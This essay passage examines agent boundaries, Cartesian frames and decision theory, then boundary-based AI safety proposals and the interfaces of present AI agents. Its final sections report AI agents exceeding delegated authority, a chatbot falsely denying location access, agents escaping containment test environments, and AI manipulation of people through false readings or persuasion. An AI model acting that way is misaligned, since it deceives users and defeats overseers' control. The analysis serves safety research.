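*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* recommends cooperating even with an imperfect copy that makes the same choice as the agent only 90% of the time. All four outcomes are then possible, so the table with the twin as the environment is a proper frame again, but it omits the correlation between the two choices. Another frame on the same four worlds has the columns "same choice" and "opposite choice". If these have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 whatever the agent does, cooperating is worth $900,000 on average and defecting is worth $101,000.

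The independence check that helped to choose between two umbrella frames would favour the frame with "same" and "opposite" columns, but a common cause can make it give the wrong answer here too. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them cancer. Only 1% of other people get cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, 99% of smokers get cancer and 99% of non-smokers don't. The check would again favour the frame with "same" and "opposite" columns, which wrongly implies that giving up smoking would prevent cancer.

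Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the cases differ because the twin computes the same function as the agent, whereas the lesion has nothing to do with how she reasons. This seems right, but one can't learn it from the frequencies alone.

### Predictors

A good predictor contains something like a copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a clear box that holds $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected the person to leave the $1,000 behind, and is otherwise empty. MacDermott and colleagues draw a causal graph with one variable, D, for the person's decision and another, D̃, for the policy that produces it. The prediction depends on the policy. One can then evaluate a choice by intervening on either variable:

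$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D = d)] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})]$$

where U is the payoff. Changing only the decision leaves the contents of the opaque box as they were, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Changing the policy changes the prediction as well. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 on average and taking both $11,000.

If both boxes are clear, the result for frames is stranger. Suppose a perfect predictor puts in the $1,000,000 exactly if the person would leave the $1,000 on seeing the money there. The person's policies lead to these worlds:

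| Policy | World |
|---|---|
| **Leave the $1,000 if the other box is full** | full; the person gets $1,000,000 |
| **Take both if it is full, leave the $1,000 if it is empty** | empty; the person gets nothing |
| **Take both in either case** | empty; the person gets $1,000 |

The person can guarantee that the box is full and can guarantee that it is empty, so whether it is full is controllable. By Garrabrant's theorem, it can't also be observable, even though the person can see the money. Garrabrant has discussed a similar case, where an agent receives a proof of what it will do and its choice determines whether it receives the proof. He wants to say that the full proof is not a true input.

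### Where the shared algorithm goes

A Markov blanket drawn around the agent's body doesn't screen off her plan from her twin's before they act. An observer who thinks their shared code is equally likely to produce cooperation or defection is missing one bit of information, which both plans contain but neither twin's senses or actions yet reveal. Critch's infiltration would still be zero, because it conditions on the agent's present internal state. That state includes her code, which fixes her next action, so knowing about the twin can't improve a prediction of that action.

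One can represent the connection by making the algorithm's output a variable. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) describes how timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's, does this by grouping all the events that result from the same calculation and adding a "logical node" with an arrow to each of them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out 6288 + 1048. A node for the answer screens one display off from the other, but the node has no location and isn't part of either calculator.

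Adding the node still leaves open where the agent ends. MacDermott and colleagues point out that "changing the twin's policy" could mean changing what the code compiles to on one machine, which changes only that machine's decision, or changing how the code compiles everywhere, which changes both decisions. An experiment could identify the interface in the umbrella example, but here one must first decide what counts as changing the agent.

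Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the function she computes, everywhere that function runs. Critch writes in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that such an agent draws her boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function. He considers this a promising way for agents to coordinate, but asks how two nearly identical algorithms would recognize, or decide, that they are the same. In his view, the theory moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space to a space of possible algorithms.

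The move also makes the unused rows harder to justify. A person who took the umbrella could have left it without breaking any law of logic. But if a function returns "cooperate" for a given input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. A frame's cells must contain possible worlds, so an agent who chooses a function's output has only one legitimate row, and she doesn't know which it is until she has decided.

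This is a case of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. Garrabrant admits that frames can't yet handle it. Ordinary probability theory has the same difficulty because it gives every logical truth a probability of one. For anyone who knew the code, the logical node would then be constant, and the twins' plans would share no information. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory's main drawback is that it lacks a good account of logically impossible hypotheticals, though they expect this to be a technical problem, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. For now, someone must supply the theory with a graph of what depends on the function's output, and they don't know how to derive one from observation.

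## Boundaries in AI safety proposals

Several researchers propose that we start with requiring an AI to leave the boundaries of people and institutions intact. This is more modest than requiring it to pursue everything people value. The AI would then have to learn what people value, which is difficult because they disagree with one another, change their minds and often can't say what they want. Chris Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) gives the example of a bacterium. To respect its boundary, we would have to avoid disrupting its membrane but wouldn't need to know its preferences.

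### Critch's case for boundaries

Critch wants to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences", mainly because different parties can check them. We can only infer someone's preferences from their behavior, but in principle anyone can count the bits of information that pass between two sets of variables. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he speculates that colonies of living systems therefore tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, even if their members want different things. He also cites the Belmont Report, which sets out US ethical principles for research on human subjects. He regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and the report as a rule that makes it respect individual autonomy.

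Counting bits is less objective than this suggests, because the count depends on where people draw the boundary. In the umbrella example, infiltration fell from 0.083 bits to zero once the view from the window counted as a sensory state. An exact count would also require probabilities for the complete state of a person and their surroundings, which nobody has. Boundaries may still be easier to agree on than preferences, but the parties would have to agree on a boundary before they could measure anything.

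Critch hopes that a better definition of boundaries will help with eight problems:

| Problem | How boundaries might help |
|---|---|
| **Containment:** confining an AI to restricted channels | Define confinement by the flow of information, not by whether the AI prefers to stay confined |
| **Corrigibility:** building an AI that accepts correction | Specify when the AI should open its own boundary to people who want to change it |
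| **Preference plasticity:** aligning an AI with people whose preferences change | Specify when people should let others, including AIs, change what they want |
| **Mesa-optimizers:** trained models that pursue goals of their own | Make the model respect the simplified picture of the world that its developers rely on |
| **Mild optimization:** doing a task without overdoing it | Define "enough" as enough to keep some living system working |
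| **Impact regularization:** penalizing side effects | Count violations of boundaries as side effects |
| **Unscoped consequentialism:** pursuing a result by any means | Give the AI a scope of work as well as a goal |
| **Counterfactuals:** defining what would have happened if the AI had chosen differently | Change only the AI's active states and let everything else proceed as usual |

These proposals are only sketches. The idea of a scope is the easiest to picture. An electrician may come into your home to make the repairs you asked for, but may not sneak in and unplug a heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. The scope limits how the electrician works as well as what the work achieves.

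Corrigibility and preference plasticity are harder because both require a boundary to open, and Critch has no rule for when it should. He points out that Bayes's theorem gives a rule for changing beliefs from evidence, but that there is no comparable rule for changing preferences.

### Safety specifications

Lakin's formal proposal is to draw a Markov blanket around each person and treat infiltration across it as the violation. He links exfiltration to privacy, but is less sure how to deal with it. Some infiltration is unavoidable, since viruses, for example, can get in without anyone's permission. To find the blankets, he suggests using algorithms that infer causal graphs from data, though these would have to track people as they move. He presents this as bare minimum safety, meant to keep people alive and in control of what is inside their boundaries, but not to ensure anything good in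 the world outside.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, gave boundaries a role in a larger safety proposal. It would confine a very capable AI and release only plans for limited tasks that verifiably meet a set of safety criteria. The proposal relies on what *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). According to this hypothesis, there is a set of harmful features of the world's future course that people can understand and can feasibly keep near zero, and keeping them all near zero would very probably prevent an existential catastrophe.

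Boundary violations are his main candidates for these features. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes his favourite goal for an early powerful AI, to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He considers this far less ambitious than giving the AI human values, but it would also achieve less. According to an explanation of the plan in the same compilation, such an AI could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the person's Markov blanket.

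Dalrymple gave a more exact definition in a comment on Lakin's post. It compares the predictions of two causal models of a person and their surroundings. The first is a simplified model in which influence passes only through the person's senses and actions. The second is the best model that has the same variables but allows any influence across the boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model worse, relative to the second, than it would have been without the action. This is close to infiltration, which is the smallest error a decision rule can make if it ignores the outside, but infiltration doesn't include the comparison with what would have happened without the action.

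Dalrymple applied the definition to several cases that another commenter had proposed. Enclosing someone's house in concrete would probably pierce their boundary, because the model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets. Adding concrete around someone who was already imprisoned would not. Destroying all of a person's food sources almost surely wouldn't pierce it either, and withholding a cure from a dying person definitely wouldn't. He therefore wants to add a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere, and doesn't claim that the definition is a complete safety specification.

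His plan became the basis of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme has since changed direction, and Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes its aim as making mathematical verification much faster and more widely usable, starting with cybersecurity. A specification might put an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. The new plan doesn't mention the boundaries of persons. It does include research on how to find out and combine the preferences of the people affected, because somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. Boundaries were supposed to let designers postpone dealing with preferences, but designers have to consider them when they write the specification.

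### Consent and welcome crossings

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple points out that his own version of boundaries lacks a way to represent consent. Without one, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour, even if the patient wanted the operation.

Critch's example of Alex and Bailey, the two cells that exchange DNA, suggests testing whether each cell's own decision rule led it to open. To pass this test, Alex must approach Bailey without disrupting Bailey's rule.

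Viruses are a harder case. As one commenter on Lakin's post observed, cells generally let viruses in, just as they let in nutrients, and it's difficult to distinguish the two without mentioning what the cell prefers. Under Critch's definition, a living system makes decisions that keep its own decision rule accurate. This suggests an answer, because a cell that a virus has taken over soon stops following its old rule, whereas a cell that absorbs sugar continues to follow it. But this answer would make voluntary euthanasia a violation, and it would permit any harm that left the rule working.

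Surgery also shows that the test must take earlier decisions into account, because an anaesthetized patient isn't deciding anything when the surgeon makes the cut. A full theory would have to specify how long consent lasts, what it covers and how someone can withdraw it. Critch calls this missing theory "boundary protocols". Dalrymple thinks these would be strictly better than his own approach if they worked, but doesn't see how to work out the mathematics.

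### Free will and privacy

Garrabrant interprets boundaries in terms of independence. If we consider only the flow of information across a boundary, and not physical objects, then keeping information inside protects privacy, and preventing outside features from controlling the inside protects free will. He doesn't turn this into a safety proposal, but Cartesian frames provide a way to do so.

For free will, let the rows of a frame be a person's options and let the columns cover everything an AI might do. We then choose a set of properties and require that the person control each of them. If they do, the AI can neither guarantee such a property nor rule it out. Suppose that the AI can lock the person's umbrella away:

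| | AI leaves it alone | AI locks it away |
|---|---|---|
| **Take umbrella** | umbrella | no umbrella |
| **Leave it** | no umbrella | no umbrella |

The person can still go without an umbrella but can't guarantee having one, so they have lost control. Deleting the right-hand column restores control. A designer could justify the deletion by giving the AI no access to the lock, or by proving that its program will never use the lock. Dalrymple's verified plans would provide such a proof.

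This version can protect things outside a person's body. Locking up the umbrella or destroying someone's food takes away control, even when it causes no infiltration. But somebody has to list the properties each person should control, which again requires knowing what people care about. The lists also can't overlap. If one person can guarantee that a monument stays standing, nobody else can guarantee that it comes down, so at most one person can control whether it stands. Frames therefore can't give everyone control over everything that matters to them.

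Requiring that an AI be unable to observe certain properties would not be enough to protect privacy, because Garrabrant's definition of observation is too strict. Suppose a person has a secret that is equally likely to be yes or no, and the AI can guess it correctly 999 times in 1,000. The AI can't observe the secret under this definition, because its guess is occasionally wrong. Yet it has obtained about 0.989 of the one bit that the secret contains, and exfiltration would show this. An AI with only one option would also violate everyone's privacy under this requirement, since an agent with one option trivially observes everything. A usable definition of privacy would have to limit how much the AI can learn, which requires probabilities.

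### Rare disasters and harmless leaks

Suppose that each day, with probability one in a million, something replaces one bit of a person's internal state with a random bit from outside and leaves a visible mark. The person's present state and senses give no clue to the outside bit. On the rare occasions when the replacement happens, the outside bit reveals one full bit about the person's next state. Otherwise it reveals nothing. Infiltration is therefore

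$$10^{-6} \times 1 + (1 - 10^{-6}) \times 0 = 10^{-6} \text{ bits}$$

Taking the maximum over time instead of the average doesn't help, because each day's figure is the same and is already an average over what might happen that day. If the same risk applied to eight billion people, about 8,000 of them would be overwritten daily.

Hidden tampering would score even lower. If the overwriting left no mark, and the person's bit would otherwise have been a fresh coin toss, infiltration would be about 7 × 10⁻¹³ bits, less than a millionth of its value for the version that is easier to detect.

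A Cartesian frame that treats chance as part of the environment has columns in which the overwriting happens. The person can't guarantee the value of their own bit in those columns, so they don't control it:

| Daily chance of overwriting | Infiltration (bits) | Does the person control the bit? |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | 0 | Yes |
| **One in a million** | 0.000001 | No |
| **One in two** | 0.5 | No |
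| **Certain** | 1 | No |

Infiltration makes a rare disaster look negligible, but a Cartesian frame contains no probabilities, so it can't distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. If we required people to keep control whatever happened by chance, no AI could pass, because a meteor or a stroke can always take control away. Somebody would have to delete the unlikely columns, and the frame can't be used to identify them.

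The number of bits is also a poor guide to harm. Suppose a harmless trace of pollen enters a person's blood, without their sensing it, on a randomly chosen half of all days. This could count as a full bit of infiltration each day, a million times as much as the overwriting, even if the overwritten bit determined whether the person lived. Frames can deal with the pollen by leaving it off the list of properties that the person should control.

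The kind of specification Ammann describes partly avoids both faults. It can require that, for every plan the AI might follow, the chance of a named harm be at most slightly higher than if the AI did nothing. This requirement covers the worst plan the AI could choose but uses the actual probabilities of natural accidents. Someone still has to name the harms and decide how much extra risk is acceptable.

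### Manipulation through the senses

Manipulation is a more serious problem for boundary-based safety because it acts through the person's senses, the channel that the boundary allows. Suppose an AI controls the weather reading in the umbrella example and makes it indicate rain every morning. The person then takes the umbrella on 80% of mornings instead of about 40%. Infiltration is zero, because its formula holds the sensory state fixed and the false reading is part of that state. The mutual information between the umbrella and the weather falls from 0.147 bits to zero, so even a measure of everything the person learned about the weather would go down.

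This lie appears in a Cartesian frame as a loss of control. If the reading is always right, the person controls whether the umbrella matches the weather. Once the AI can falsify the reading, the person can no longer guarantee a match, though they still control whether they have an umbrella.

A Cartesian frame can't detect persuasion that works without deception. Suppose the AI presents an argument for taking an umbrella that almost everyone finds irresistible. The person's table still has a row for ignoring the argument, so they control everything they did before. Persuasion affects which row the person chooses, which the frame doesn't represent. Critch's test for a welcome crossing doesn't help much either, because the person's own decision rule led them to agree.

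In a comment on Lakin's post, Dalrymple argued that ordinary speech doesn't pierce a person's boundary, but that sounds would if they caused damage or went beyond the conditions under which a person normally operates. An advertisement might pierce the boundary, depending on whether its effect resembles that of typical human interaction. He called this a "weak point" of the concept, because familiar kinds of advertising are already "pretty bad".

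He suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people. Less capable AIs would examine every proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This might be reasonable for an AI that only designs power grids, but it would make an AI adviser useless. He also mentions a criterion for deception, but it requires treating mental states as beliefs about the world, which he thinks isn't entirely accurate.

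Privacy may help here. Lakin suggests that other agents are sovereign from our point of view only to the extent that we lack information about their internal states. An AI that could simulate a person from a detailed brain scan could try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the person the one that worked. Limiting exfiltration would make this harder, though it wouldn't protect people from arguments that work on nearly everyone.

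### Whose boundaries count

Dalrymple wants to protect the boundaries of moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally. He mainly means humans, but also to some degree animals and plants, and perhaps nations and institutions. Markov blankets alone can't pick out moral patients, because there are far too many blankets. One commenter on Critch's post asked at what age a child has a full boundary, and what happens to a person's boundary if they gradually lose their agency before dying. Neither question has a clear answer in terms of bits or options.

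Institutions raise a further difficulty because law and custom partly determine their boundaries. A commenter on Dalrymple's interview pointed out that property rights and the powers of a municipality vary from place to place. He saw this as an advantage because designers could build systems around the boundaries that local law already protects. But those systems would also reproduce any injustice in the law, and they would lack the neutral, measurable standard that attracted Critch to boundaries, which he explicitly distinguishes from arbitrary social norms.

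An AI can also do great harm without crossing a boundary. A commenter on the compilation imagined an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to support themselves, and then stops. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support them, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This reply extends the boundary from a person's body to agreements about their future, which no Markov blanket around the body includes.

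In another example, from a comment on Lakin's post, somebody hurts a man named Steve by creating minds that he would care about and making them suffer, without telling him. Nothing passes through Steve's boundary in either direction. Designers could add a rule against this, but a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find other methods that no human had anticipated. According to a later version of the argument, a boundary can reliably protect Steve only if it also gives him a say in which preferences about him the AI adopts. This seems right for an AI that is hostile and much cleverer than its designers. The argument is a weaker objection to a proposal for limiting accidents by an AI that has no wish to hurt anyone.

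Demski told Lakin that he hoped to define mathematically what it means for one agent to be "trying not to violate" another's boundary. The proposals above don't address trying, since infiltration measures what gets through, including by accident, and a frame describes what could happen. Someone who bumps into a stranger in the dark may have been trying to avoid it, while the AI that torments Steve's friends is obeying the letter of the rule. A definition of trying would have to include what the AI believes about the other agent's boundary and how those beliefs affect its choices.

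### The interfaces of present AI agents

With present AI agents, unlike cells, somebody has designed the interface. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes their usual construction.

According to this 2026 paper, a language model is the agent's learned core and produces text. Engineered software, called the runtime, turns some of that text into actions, such as searching the web or running code. The runtime also stores memories, enforces permissions and determines when the agent stops. The name refers to Descartes's division between mind and body, but here the model and the runtime are both parts of the agent.

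A designer can therefore draw the agent's boundary around the model alone or around the model and its runtime. In the first case the agent's options are the texts it can produce, and in the second they are the actions the runtime can carry out. If the model has no other channel, a complete log of the text passing between it and the runtime is a path blanket. Developers can keep such a log, whereas nobody can record everything a cell membrane does. But reading the log doesn't necessarily explain the model's behaviour, because the model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its answers.

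Training can also move control across the cut. When developers train models on the results of long series of actions, the models learn when to stop, retry or use a tool. Rules that engineers once wrote into the runtime become learned behavior, though the interface may look the same. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that even a model that can only give advice can exert control, since its recommendations may shape what people believe and which options they consider.

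*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found 16 production systems that let people specify which tools, files, networks or computing environments an agent can access. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) formally defines such limits as a delegation envelope, the set of available actions that meet four conditions on the action's meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must refer the matter to someone else or refrain outside it. A second version covers cases where it is uncertain whether an action meets the conditions, and requires more confidence for more severe actions. This lets a designer treat a rare disaster differently from a harmless leak, provided that someone can score severity.

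These limits concern what a user has delegated, which can be much narrower than what the software permits. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 incidents and found that in 261 of them the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one, Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. An agent may also lose track of a limit while still pursuing its task. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) investigates this, including whether it happens when software summarizes the agent's working record and leaves out the authorization rules.

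A designer's list of options can also be wrong. During 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments their developers had built to contain them. A Cartesian frame based on the intended design would have had no row for the escape, so a proof about that frame would not have covered it. Developers therefore also have to monitor what leaves the test environment, including through channels they didn't know existed.
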